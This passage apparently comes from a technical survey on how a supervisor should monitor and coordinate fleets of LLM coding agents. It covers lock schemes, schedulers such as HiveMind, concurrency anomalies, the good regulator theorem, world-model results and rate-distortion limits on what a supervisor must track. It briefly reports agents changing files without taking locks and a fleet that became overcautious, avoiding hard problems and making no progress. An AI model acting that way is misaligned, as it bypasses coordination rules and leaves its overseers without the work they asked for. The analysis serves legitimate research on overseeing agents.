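Besides the agents that held the lock too long or forgot to release it, some failed while holding it, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock at all. Even a supervisor with a perfect record of the locks would miss those last changes, because the record would not include them. Lin's later post, *Towards self-driving codebases*, adds that more prompting did not help. Prompting did help in the dining-philosophers game, but the program running that game enforced the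 rules about who could hold a fork, so the prompt only had to supply an order. Cursor's agents had to respect the lock by themselves.

Cursor next removed the lock. Agents could read the file freely, and a write failed if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but the agents became cautious. They made small, safe changes and avoided the hard problems, so work continued for long periods without progress. Because no agent was stuck waiting, a supervisor with the five state labels would have judged the fleet healthy.

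The version that worked divided the agents by role. Planners explore the code and create tasks, and can start more planners for particular areas. Workers each take one task, finish it and push their changes, without coordinating with other workers. At the end of each cycle, a judge agent decides whether to continue. Cursor also tried an integrator agent, which checked quality and resolved conflicts, but removed it because hundreds of workers had to send their changes through it. According to Lin, the workers could handle conflicts themselves.

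With planners and workers, the fleet spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and wrote more than a million lines of code. Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*, quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as saying that the browser "kind of works". Lin's post is a company's description of its own product and includes no controlled comparison of the three schemes. The throughput figure for the lock scheme is also rough, since the later post gives it as one to three agents instead of two or three.

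Cursor later made a closer comparison. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin reports that an older and a newer version of the fleet each rebuilt SQLite, a widely used database program, from its manual, using the same language models and time budget. In the runs with Grok 4.5, the old fleet made 68,000 commits (saved sets of changes) in its first two hours, about 70 times the new fleet's pace. A supervisor that measured progress by commits would have rated the old fleet far higher.

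The old fleet had accumulated more than 70,000 merge conflicts before Cursor paused it. One file alone had 7,771 conflicts among 1,173 agents. Planners that did not know about each other had also built three separate SQL packages. The new fleet had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours and passed 80% of the test queries. A conflict arises between two agents' changes, so it does not show up in the total number of commits or in any one agent's list of commits.

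*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a similar problem among sixteen agents at Anthropic. Nicholas Carlini had each agent claim a task by creating a lock file with the task's name. This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests to choose from. When the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes, so the sixteen agents achieved no more than one would have.

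Carlini solved this by changing the work, without needing a better model of the agents. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection with the agents' own compiler. Different agents then found different bugs in different files.

### Is contention a job for a scheduler?

That remedy suggests an objection to most of this section. For decades, operating systems have shared processors and memory among competing programs by using a scheduler, a program that decides which request goes ahead and when. The scheduler doesn't need information about what the programs are for. If a scheduler can keep agents within a quota, the supervisor has no reason to model contention.

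Agyemang and colleagues built HiveMind to manage the agents' call quota. It passes the agents' calls to the provider, holding them back when too many are in progress or the minute's quota is nearly used up. After an error, it halves the number of calls it allows at once, then raises the number gradually while the provider responds quickly. It also resends failed calls, after a delay that doubles with each attempt and includes a random part, so the agent gets a slow answer instead of an error.

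In six simulated scenarios with ten or more agents, 73% to 100% of agents died without coordination, compared with 0% to 18% with HiveMind. To see which parts of HiveMind mattered, Agyemang and colleagues re-created the incident with eleven agents and switched some parts off. Nine agents died with only the cap on simultaneous calls, seven died with everything except the central retry, and none died with the full system. But the full system lost two of eleven agents in the main comparison of the same scenario, so results vary from run to run and small differences mean little. The uncoordinated agents also made no retries of their own. Agyemang and colleagues argue that such retries would arrive together and trigger the limit again, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Their trials with real models, run on local machines, had no failures with or without HiveMind, so these trials confirm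 only that HiveMind adds little delay.

A scheduler that limited the twenty coding agents to a total of 600 calls a minute would end the rejections, and the supervisor could drop its quota alarm. The scheduler wouldn't make the provider any faster. If 37.5% of calls still timed out, the fleet would still get 375 answers a minute.

Scheduling also helps with memory. Zou and colleagues completed all 75 tasks in 3,254 seconds using a scheduler that staggered commands according to their needs. The unscheduled run completed 64 in 3,392 seconds. Reserving each task's peak memory from start to finish also allowed all 75 to complete, but took 6,837 seconds. The figures appear to come from one run of each method, though chance is unlikely to explain why reserving memory took more than twice as long as staggering commands.

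Yet these schedulers work only because they contain a model of the agents. HiveMind tracks how many calls are in progress, how many the fleet has made in the last minute and how long recent answers took. It also holds calls back, so it is itself a supervisor, with a coarse model that suits one kind of failure. The memory scheduler needs more detail. The agents' own estimates of memory use were off by an average of 420 MB per command, about a tenth of the machine's memory. Zou and colleagues scale each new estimate by the typical ratio of actual to declared use over the previous 256 commands, which cuts the average error to 43 MB. Someone still has to decide what to represent, but scheduling leaves much less to decide.

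*PeakBench* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that the right numbers matter more than general ability. It tested eight language models on 300 tasks, each requiring several software tools. It measured how well the models worked out which steps depend on which and, separately, how well they chose when to start each step, given the correct dependencies, without overloading the machine. The overload score combined how far demand exceeded capacity and for how long. GPT-5 was the best at dependencies but scored 3.70 on overload, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked sixth at dependencies but had the lowest overload score, 3.46.

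In that test the models did not know how much memory or processor time each step would take. When Chen and colleagues supplied those figures and the machine's capacity, all eight models produced faster schedules and seven reduced overload. The best model's overload was 2.94, compared with 2.93 for a conventional scheduling rule and 5.87 for starting every step as soon as possible. Running the steps one at a time also gave 2.93, so most of the remaining overload probably came from single steps too big for the smaller machines. The tests cover one agent's own tool calls rather than a fleet, but they support the objection in one respect, since an ordinary scheduling program does about as well as the best language model once the loads are known.

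Scheduling can therefore prevent breaches of a known quota, memory shortages, and deadlocks over known locks if every agent must take the locks in a fixed order, but only for resources that somebody thought to schedule. After Cursor limited its agents' memory use, the disk became the bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling at once. Agyemang and colleagues point out that HiveMind doesn't address two agents writing to the same file.

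A coarse model only partly handles stuck agents. In simulations of a heavily loaded system, the scheduler in *AgentRM* reduced the number of unrecovered stuck tasks from 29 to 7, although the paper's abstract reports that none were left. The scheduler frees a slot when a task has hung for more than 30 seconds. The simulation specifies which tasks have hung, but a real supervisor would have to distinguish a hung agent from one that is thinking for a long time, and coding agents often think for minutes.

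A scheduler offers little help when every request is legitimate and arrives on time but the results don't fit together. Lyu and Zhang recorded such a case on a live system. One agent had to repair every service that was running a faulty version of its software. Another had to create a trial copy of one of those services, which would be released to a few users. The first agent listed the services before the trial copy existed, and the second copied the faulty version before the repair. Both agents completed their tasks and reported success, but the trial copy still had the faulty software and was due to receive live traffic. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have been sound.

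The same thing can happen to the coding agents. Agent 5 renames a function. Agent 9, which read the old code ten minutes earlier, writes a new file that uses the old name. Both merges go through because the agents changed different files, and each agent's tests passed on its own copy of the project. The merged project doesn't build, even though the supervisor's quota figures, lock records and state labels are all in order.

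Strict locking would prevent this if agents locked everything they read, but agents read very widely. On ten tasks chosen to provoke conflicts, Lyu and Zhang found that locking led to 0.81 deadlocks per trial and was only 1.04 times as fast as having the agents work one at a time. With no coordination, just 13% of trials ended correctly. Their method notifies an agent when something it has read has changed, and lets the agent judge whether its plan still holds. This came within 5% of the correctness of working one at a time and was 1.4 times as fast. It requires the system to record which agent read what, and when, which is information about the relations between agents.

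Another solution is to let only one agent write. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) finds that current multi-agent frameworks mostly avoid acting on outdated information, because they allow a single writer, give each call fresh data or run the agents in strict stages. Walden Yan, writing for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, reports in *Multi-Agents* (2026) that in the setups that work in practice, several agents contribute ideas but the writing stays in a single thread. Yan thinks fleets with many parallel writers still see little real adoption. Cursor's hundreds of workers are an exception. Someone might want such a fleet because limiting the writing to one agent loses most of the speed that makes twenty coding agents attractive.

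Even with many writers, some failures come from disagreement rather than timing. Cursor's planners knew about each other but kept changing the same files back and forth because they disagreed about the design. Even if a scheduler had ordered their changes perfectly, each planner would still have undone the other's work. Lin observes that merging tools can't settle a disagreement. In response, Cursor had agents write their design decisions in shared documents and link the code to them, and had another agent reconcile any documents that contradicted each other.

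## What is the least a supervisor must model to decide well?

A supervisor can safely treat two situations as the same if it would do the same thing in both. The alarms on call rates failed because they merged situations that need different responses. So the least detail a supervisor needs depends on what it can do and what it is trying to achieve, as well as on how complicated its agents are. Several results, the oldest from the 1950s, make this more precise.

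### Enough responses for the problems

W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), treated regulation as a game. An opponent picks a disturbance D. The regulator sees it and picks a response R, and a table gives the outcome E. Ashby assumed that under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, so the regulator can't make them all harmless by always doing the same thing. The law of requisite variety then states that

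H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R),

where H is entropy in bits. The regulator can reduce the variety of outcomes only by as much as the variety of its own responses.

The response R depends only on the disturbance D, so their joint entropy is H(D). It also equals H(R) + H(D | R), where H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the disturbance that remains once we know the response. Ashby assumes that, given the response, the outcome E is at least as uncertain as the disturbance, so H(D | R) ≤ H(E | R) ≤ H(E). Therefore H(D) ≤ H(R) + H(E).

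Suppose the fleet of twenty coding agents has one problem an hour, equally likely to be a breach of the call quota, a looping agent, a deadlock or a full disk. Each problem has one cure, and the wrong cure has no effect. H(D) is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A supervisor with all four cures can reduce H(E) to zero by solving the problem every hour. If it has only the cures for the quota breach and the loop, H(R) is at most 1 bit, so H(E) must be at least 1 bit. H(E) is actually 1.5 bits, because half the hours end with the problem solved, a quarter with a deadlock and a quarter with a full disk. The law gives a minimum that the supervisor may not be able to reach.

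The law doesn't apply if the disturbances resolve without the supervisor's help. For example, if the agents' own retries fix every kind of brief network error, those errors all have the same outcome and the supervisor doesn't need to respond to any of them.

The law is about responses, but the number of responses also limits how much detail a decision can use. Suppose the supervisor can leave the fleet alone, slow every agent equally or restart any one of the twenty. It then has 22 possible responses, so for a single decision it only has to place the situation in one of 22 classes. Recording the class takes at most 4.5 bits, compared with up to 47 for a full row of state labels. Working out the right class may take far more information (finding a deadlock requires the table of locks), but the supervisor can discard that information after deciding unless a later decision will need it.

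### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, argue that regulators must model the systems they regulate. In one of their examples, the regulator is an airport control tower and the system S includes the aircraft's positions and remaining fuel. The regulator's action R and the state of the system together determine the outcome Z. Conant and Ashby define the best regulators as those that minimize the entropy H(Z), which makes outcomes as predictable as possible. They prove that the simplest of the best regulators follows a mapping h : S → R, which assigns one action to each state of the system.

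The proof has two steps:

1. Suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. It could take the action with the commoner outcome more often. This would make the probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal and so lower the entropy. A regulator that already has the lowest possible entropy therefore can't be mixing actions in this way, and all the actions it takes in a given state must lead to the same outcome.
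2. If they all lead to the same outcome, the regulator can keep one of them and drop the rest without changing H(Z). Once it has done this in every state, it has exactly one action for each.

For example, suppose an agent hangs a fifth of the time and a restart always fixes it. If the supervisor tosses a coin to decide whether to restart a hung agent, it ends up with a working agent 90% of the time, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.469 bits. If it always restarts a hung agent, it always ends up with a working one, and the entropy of the outcome is zero.

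Conant and Ashby acknowledge that a needlessly complicated regulator may do just as well without following such a mapping. Their proof also assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay fixed. If these probabilities drift slowly, the best mapping changes with them, so the regulator needs a model that changes over time.

Conant and Ashby's theorem doesn't require a detailed model, because h, its mapping from system states to regulator actions, can send many states to the same action. This is much weaker than the one-to-one match suggested by their abstract, which describes the regulator as isomorphic to the system. For example, a supervisor that slows the fleet when it exceeds 600 calls a minute, and otherwise leaves it alone, maps every possible joint state to one of two actions. It is a good regulator in Conant and Ashby's sense if those two actions are all it needs to make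 outcomes as predictable as possible.

### Is a rule from states to actions a model?

The main criticism is that the "model" in the theorem is only a rule for choosing actions. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, points out that a regulator would count as a model of the system if it just copied the system's state as its output. The proof also gives the regulator perfect knowledge of the state, so it never has to infer it. Another post, *Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem*, concludes that the main theorem is correct but trivial.

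The definition of success is also odd, because a supervisor would meet it by restarting all twenty agents every few seconds. The outcome would be perfectly predictable, since no work would get done.

Wentworth repairs the theorem in stages. The regulator now maximizes expected utility instead of minimizing entropy, and it receives evidence X about the system, such as traces, instead of the state itself. The evidence determines a posterior, which is the probability of each state given X. If two pieces of evidence give the same posterior, the decision problem is the same, so the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way. It behaves as though it had computed the posterior and then discarded the evidence. But it could be looking up its response in a table, so this still doesn't show that it contains a model.

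To get that result, Wentworth adds a delay. The regulator sees X and stores a summary M. A second input Y arrives later and determines which decision the regulator faces. Storing information takes resources, so M should contain as little as possible while still allowing the best decision for every Y. Suppose any two different posteriors lead to different best decisions for at least one Y. Then M must differ between them, or the regulator would sometimes decide badly. If two values of X lead to the same posterior, storing them differently would waste space. So M must contain exactly the information in the posterior, which is everything X reveals about the system.

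For the coding agents, X is the traces, M is the supervisor's notes, and Y is whatever the supervisor has to decide later, such as who broke the build or whether the fleet can take on ten more agents. If the range of possible decisions is wide enough, the notes have to preserve all the information about the fleet in the traces. If the supervisor will only ever have to decide whether to slow all the agents, Wentworth's condition fails and much shorter notes will do.

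Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, redefine what it means to have a model. They count an agent as a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, it and its environment stay within a set of acceptable states forever. For deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, they prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently with what it senses.

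Some simple machines regulate well with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues account for them by allowing the beliefs an observer attributes to a regulator to be trivial. For example, a scheduler that lets through 600 calls a minute and holds back the rest keeps the fleet within its quota whatever the agents do. An observer could therefore interpret it as having a single, unchanging belief that the agents might be doing anything. This description seems right, but it makes "every good regulator has a model" a weak reason to build a detailed model.

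### Supervisors with many goals

A stronger result applies to agents that can achieve many different goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
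- The transition probabilities don't change, every state is reachable from every other, and there are at least two actions.
- The agent doesn't choose at random. Its history and its goal determine its action.
- A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

Anyone who can see what the agent chooses when given different goals can then recover an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

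|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The method works like a series of bets. Suppose restarting a hung agent works 70% of the time. Before 100 restarts, we ask a supervisor to choose between aiming for at most r successes and aiming for more than r. A good supervisor will choose "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large, switching when r is close to 70. We can infer the probability from where it switches, even if the supervisor has never represented that probability as a number.

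If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.24 for goals with 11 steps and 0.075 for goals with 101. The bound is much less informative about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error for 101 steps can be as large as 0.0047, almost five times P. A supervisor could therefore be good at a very wide range of goals and still act as though a rare kind of deadlock never happens.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their trained agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the fourth assumption, but the average error still fell roughly as 1/√n. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on meeting the assumption exactly, though the environment was tiny.

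By contrast, they also prove that an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything useful about the transition probabilities. It only has to know which action is best. A supervisor that just decides whether to slow the fleet this minute is in roughly this position.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the original theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, as any supervisor of language-model agents does, and to agents that choose partly at random. The estimates are less accurate for agents that choose partly at random, and the proof requires δ to be below one half. Cifuentes also shows that agents need to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem requires.

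Richens and colleagues note that their theorem shows only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) also points out that a world model doesn't have to capture every aspect of the environment. So a supervisor with varied, long-term responsibilities can't avoid learning a good deal about how its fleet behaves, while one that makes a single recurring decision can manage with very little. Most supervisors are somewhere in between and have to work out which details matter for their decisions.

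### Three ways to merge models of another agent

Pynadath and Marsella (2007), in *Minimal Mental Models*, give procedures for doing this. An agent starts with a list of candidate models of another agent, and adds each one to a shorter list only if it differs in a way that matters from those already there. They propose three tests for leaving a model out:

- **Behavioural equivalence.** The model predicts the same behaviour as one already on the list.
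- **Utility equivalence.** The predicted behaviour may differ, but the modeller loses nothing by mistaking this model for one already on the list.
- **Approximate utility equivalence.** The mistake costs the modeller no more than a chosen threshold θ.

For the last two tests, the modeller works out the utility, u_right, that it would get from its best response to an agent of type m. It then works out the utility, u_wrong, that it would get against the same agent by using its best response to a different model, m′. It can leave m out if u_right − u_wrong ≤ θ, with θ = 0 for exact utility equivalence.

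Pynadath and Marsella tried the tests in a simulated classroom, in which a bully decides whether to pick on a victim. The bully likes having power, making an onlooker laugh and harming the victim. Punishment reduces the bully's power. A teacher can do nothing, or can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. That gives the teacher seven actions for each of four combinations of what the bully and the onlooker do, or 7⁴ = 2,401 possible policies. The teacher's choice depends on how much weight it gives each of the three students. With weights in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, there are 66 possible teachers. Pynadath and Marsella created 66 types of bully in the same way and had each type shorten the list of teachers.

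The table gives the number of bully types that ended up with a list of each length:

| Test | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| Same utility | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 10% | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 25% | 16 | 44 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Loss of up to 50% | 29 | 35 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the reduction came from the first test, which cut 66 models to four or five without any loss. Across all 4,356 pairs of bully and teacher, the teacher chose only eight of its 2,401 policies. Most of the others made no sense given what the bully wanted. For instance, no teacher would punish a bully for behaving well and ignore bad behaviour, because every bully prefers to avoid punishment.

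Utility equivalence removed distinctions that made no difference to a particular bully. A bully that cares only about hurting the victim doesn't need to predict whether it will be punished itself, but it does need to predict whether the teacher will punish the onlooker, because the onlooker's laughter also hurts the victim. Two supervisors of the same fleet may likewise need different models if one is responsible for costs and the other for security.

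With a tolerance of 10%, seven types of bully could stop distinguishing between teachers altogether. Another type still needed four models even when it would accept a loss of 25%, and dropping any of them could have reduced its expected utility by up to half. The same tolerance can therefore allow very different amounts of simplification. The method can be used in other settings, although the exact numbers are specific to this small classroom, as Pynadath and Marsella acknowledge.

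The loss from a mistake can also depend on its direction. Suppose two coding agents are waiting, either in a queue or in a deadlock. A restart loses 10 minutes of work, and leaving a deadlock alone loses 60. If the supervisor mistakes a queue for a deadlock, it restarts the agents needlessly and loses 10 minutes. Mistaking a deadlock for a queue loses 50 minutes more than a restart would have. With a threshold of 20 minutes, the supervisor can treat every queue as a deadlock but can't treat every deadlock as a queue. If "deadlock" is already on its list of models, the procedure will leave out "queue", but if "queue" came first, it will keep both. The length of the list can therefore depend on the order in which the supervisor considers the models.

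The test measures the loss assuming m is true, however unlikely m is, so the supervisor won't discard a damaging kind of deadlock just because it happens once in a thousand hours.

Treating behaviourally equivalent models as interchangeable is unsafe if the modeller cares about the other agent's hidden state for its own sake. Pynadath and Marsella's example is a teacher who would rather be liked than feared, even if the students are equally obedient either way. Supervisors also face a more practical difficulty, because the tests for equivalence compare what an agent would do in every relevant situation. A program could calculate this for the classroom example, but nobody can for a language-model agent. A supervisor has only the agent's past behaviour, and two agents that have behaved identically so far may act differently in a situation new to both.

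### Replacing the full set of models

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) builds behavioural equivalence into a planning method. These diagrams are a graphical version of the interactive POMDP. The number of candidate models of another agent grows quickly as the planner looks further ahead, because that agent's beliefs depend on what it has observed. In the two-player tiger game, the other player can hear six combinations of growls and creaks after each action, so one model can become six after one step and 36 after two.

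Zeng and Doshi first solve each candidate model to find the other agent's best plan. They group the models that have the same plan, keep one representative of each group and delete the others. The result is a behaviourally minimal set, in which no two models predict the same behaviour. The representative m̂ receives the combined probability of its group. For each physical state s,

b̂(m̂ | s) = Σ b(m | s),

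where the sum runs over all the models m in the group.

Zeng and Doshi prove that this leaves the solution unchanged. The reason is that a model affects the planner's decision only through the behaviour it predicts. Suppose agent 5 is holding back from merging its code. There is a 50% chance that it expects agent 9 to merge first and a 30% chance that its instructions tell it to let agent 9 go first. There is also a 20% chance that it is about to merge anyway. If the first two explanations lead to the same behaviour in every case, some move by the supervisor has the same value v under both. Let its value be w if agent 5 is about to merge. The expected value of the move is

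0.5v + 0.3v + 0.2w = 0.8v + 0.2w.

A supervisor with only two models would calculate the right-hand side, so it would rank its moves in the same order and make the same choice. It doesn't need to represent agent 5's beliefs about agent 9 in this case, but it would if the two explanations predicted different behaviour.

Two models of another agent are behaviourally equivalent only if they agree on its whole plan, including what it would do after each possible observation. In one of Zeng and Doshi's examples, based on the tiger game, there are three models of the other player, who believes that the tiger is behind the left door with a probability of 1%, 5% or 50%. In all three, the player would start by listening. After a growl from the right, the player would open the left door in the first two models but listen again in the third, so only the first two are equivalent.

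Zeng and Doshi also propose a looser rule, action equivalence, which groups all three because they share the same next action. There can then be no more groups than actions, and the tiger game has three actions. But members of a group may act differently after that, so the planner has to estimate how likely each group is to turn into each of the others. This usually makes the solution approximate.

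Finding the groups exactly requires solving every model first, which is slow. Zeng and Doshi save time by skipping any model whose beliefs are very close to those of one they have already solved. In their experiments, this was about ten times faster than an earlier method of clustering models, with a similar loss in decision quality.

### Merging states instead of models

Research on reinforcement learning asks a similar question about states of the world. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, brought earlier rules for merging states into one framework. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can see the current state. Three of the rules, from strictest to loosest, are useful for comparison:

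- **Bisimulation** merges two states if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities.
- **Equal values** merges them if every action has the same long-run value in both, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.
- **Same best action** merges them if the same action is best in both.

Behavioural equivalence most resembles bisimulation, since both preserve predictions about what will happen. But Zeng and Doshi explain that bisimulation compares states within one model using only the model's definition, while behavioural equivalence compares different models by their solutions. Utility equivalence is closer to the rule about the best action, because the modeller loses no utility by confusing two models if the same response is best for both.

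A supervisor that merges states because they have the same best action can plan badly. Suppose it should leave the fleet alone both when the agents are working well and when they are working badly but a restart would make things worse. If it merges these two states, it will give them the same value, so it may take an earlier step that leads to the bad one, such as adding ten more agents.

The exact rules also rarely apply, because two situations are seldom exactly alike. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) therefore studies merging states that are nearly the same. This is the counterpart of Pynadath and Marsella's threshold. A supervisor should consider how many decisions it will make when setting such a threshold, because an error that wastes one minute of an agent's time wastes an hour if repeated 60 times.

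### One agent and twenty

Suppose agent 12 is the only agent using a quota of 600 calls a minute. It sometimes makes 25 calls a minute and sometimes 40. Its supervisor should leave it alone in both cases, so mistaking one rate for the other does no harm. The two rates are utility equivalent, and the supervisor can record both as "normal".

If the supervisor does the same for each of the twenty agents, it will record "normal" twenty times whether the fleet is making 500 calls a minute or 800. With k agents at the higher rate, the total is 500 + 15k. Six busy agents bring it to 590, which is within the quota, and a seventh brings it to 605, which exceeds it. The supervisor should then respond, but its record will be unchanged.

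The supervisor merged too much because it tested each agent without considering the others. When six other agents are busy, agent 12's rate determines whether the fleet exceeds its quota, so 25 and 40 are no longer equivalent. Testing each agent's rates against everything the others could be doing would also fail, because the supervisor could then merge almost nothing. Even 31 and 32 calls a minute need different responses if the other nineteen agents are making 569 between them, because the total is 600 in one case and 601, which is over the quota, in the other.

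The supervisor has to test equivalence on the whole fleet instead, treating each row of twenty rates as one situation and asking whether two rows call for the same response. If each agent has two possible rates, there are about a million possible rows (2²⁰) but only 21 possible totals. If the supervisor only has to decide whether to slow all the agents equally, the rows fall into two classes, those with six or fewer busy agents and those with seven or more. To decide how much to slow them, it needs the total. At 800 calls a minute, for example, every agent has to drop to 75% of its current rate.

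More generally, let x₁ to x₂₀ be the agents' rates and let a be the supervisor's action. If its utility depends on the rates only through their sum,

u(a, x₁, …, x₂₀) = g(a, x₁ + … + x₂₀),

then any two rows with the same sum are utility equivalent, and the supervisor loses nothing by keeping only the total. Zeng and Doshi's framework allows for this kind of treatment, since a planner can use a single model that predicts the joint behaviour of several agents.

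The total is no longer enough once the supervisor can act on individual agents. If it can also restart a runaway agent, it must know which agent is making the calls. If it can break deadlocks, it needs a record of which agents are waiting for which others. Each new kind of response can require the supervisor to distinguish situations it could previously treat as the same.

To act before the quota is breached, a supervisor has to track the share of calls that time out as well as the total number of calls. Conant and Ashby give the example of a cow keeping warm. One mechanism in the cow's brain generates more heat, but only after its blood has cooled. Normally, nerves in the skin sense the cold air and the body responds before the blood temperature falls. A supervisor that watches only total calls is like the slower mechanism. Two fleets may both be making 590 calls a minute, but if one fleet's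 provider has begun to slow down, its agents will soon be resending calls that time out. Bisimulation would distinguish these two situations because they lead to different later states.

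## What should a supervisor leave out when its capacity is fixed?

A supervisor can merge situations that call for the same response without making its decisions worse, but the distinctions that remain may still exceed its capacity. It then has to drop some that matter, starting with those that matter least. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study message compression, is the standard way to work out how much worse decisions must get when information is limited.

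### Bits and losses

Let X be the true situation of the fleet and Z the supervisor's description of it. The rate is the mutual information between the two, I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z), which is the number of bits by which the description reduces uncertainty about the situation. The distortion d(x, z) is the loss that the supervisor suffers if the situation is x and its description is z. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average loss within a limit D:

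R(D) = min I(X; Z), subject to E[d(X, Z)] ≤ D.

The distortion-rate function D(R), the inverse of the rate-distortion function R(D), gives the smallest average loss for a fixed number of bits. Arumugam, Goodman and colleagues (2022) note in *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* that R(D) is convex and never rises as D grows. Each additional bit therefore reduces the loss by no more than the one before.

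Suppose each of the twenty coding agents is waiting half the time, independently of the others. An exact list of who is waiting takes 20 bits. If the supervisor can tolerate a list that is wrong about a share D of the agents, it needs R(D) = 1 − H(D) bits per agent, where H is the binary entropy function. At D = 0.11 this is 0.5 bits, so a supervisor that can tolerate errors on roughly two of the twenty agents needs only about 10 bits.

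R(D) is the minimum rate, and a supervisor that has to act now may need a higher one, because codes that come close to the minimum compress many minutes of records together. A single yes/no report can't be sent in half a bit.

### One report a minute

The choice of loss measure can reverse the choice of what to report. Suppose the fleet overloads its call quota in 10% of minutes, and missing this causes a loss of 10. Some agent is stuck in 30% of minutes, and missing that causes a loss of 1. The supervisor can receive one yes/no report a minute, and a report of a problem prevents the whole loss from that problem. The supervisor acts only on a report, because slowing the fleet or restarting agents unnecessarily would do more harm than good.

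| Question the report answers | Information in the report | Expected loss that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 1.3 a minute |
| Is any agent stuck? | 0.881 bits | 1.0 a minute |
| Is the quota overloaded? | 0.469 bits | 0.3 a minute |

A supervisor given only the report on stuck agents gets almost twice as much information as one given only the report on the quota, but is left with more than three times the loss. If it always guesses that the quota is fine, it is wrong about the quota in 10% of minutes, whereas a supervisor that knows only about the quota and always guesses that nobody is stuck is wrong in 30%. A model trained to predict the fleet as accurately as possible, with room for only one of these signals, would therefore keep the report on stuck agents, even though the quota report leaves less loss.

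A vaguer report can carry even more information. If the two problems are independent, "something is wrong" is true in 37% of minutes and carries 0.951 bits, but the supervisor then has to guess which fix to apply.

Reporting overload is better as long as the penalty for missing it is more than 3 or, with a penalty of 10, as long as overload happens in more than 3% of minutes.

*An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) studied systems in which a small language model summarises long documents and a larger one answers questions from the summary. The final results were better when each token of the summary carried more bits about the document, with a correlation of magnitude 0.84. A summariser with 7 billion parameters conveyed 5.5 times as many bits per token as a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same family, and was 1.6 times as accurate.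 These measurements may not mean that more information is always better.

But He and colleagues show the summariser the question before it writes, so extra bits are likely to be useful ones. A program that summarises agents' traces for a supervisor often isn't told what the supervisor will need to decide. Even when the summarisers were given the question, 30.4% of their errors were omissions of details that the answer required.

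### Value equivalence

*Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) applies rate-distortion theory to an agent that must learn about its environment while acting in it. The paper measures loss using value equivalence, an idea from Christopher Grimm and colleagues. Value equivalence resembles the utility equivalence that supervisors can use to merge models of another agent, but it compares models of a whole environment.

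A model of an environment predicts the immediate reward and the next state. Given a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and a function V that says how much each state is worth, we can use the model to estimate the value of being in state s:

B V(s) = E[reward now + V(next state)].

Two models are value equivalent for given sets of policies and value functions if this estimate is always the same in both.

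Suppose normal work is worth 10, a queue is worth 6 and a deadlock is worth 2. One model predicts that restarting agent 8 always leaves the fleet in a queue. Another predicts that a restart leads to normal work half the time and a deadlock half the time. The expected value of the next state is 6 under both models, so a supervisor with these values can use either, even though they predict different events. For a supervisor that values a deadlock at 0, the second model's estimate falls to 5 and the two are no longer equivalent.

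If the sets of policies and value functions are complete, only the true model counts as equivalent. Narrowing the sets lets more models count as equivalent, and some of these will be simpler than the true model.

A very limited agent may be unable to learn even the simplest of these models, so Arumugam and Van Roy tolerate some error. They measure this error as the largest squared difference between the two models' estimates, over all the states, policies and value functions considered.

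### Learning a simplified world

Their algorithm is for an agent that faces K episodes of H steps each, with a reward between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent starts with beliefs about what the environment might be like and a tolerated loss D. In each episode it goes through six steps:

1. Using its current beliefs, it works out which compression keeps the fewest bits about the environment while holding the expected loss to D.
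2. It draws one possible environment at random, choosing likelier ones more often.
3. It passes this environment through the compression to get a simpler one.
4. It works out the best policy for the simpler environment.
5. It follows that policy for the episode and records what happens.
6. It updates its beliefs about the full environment.

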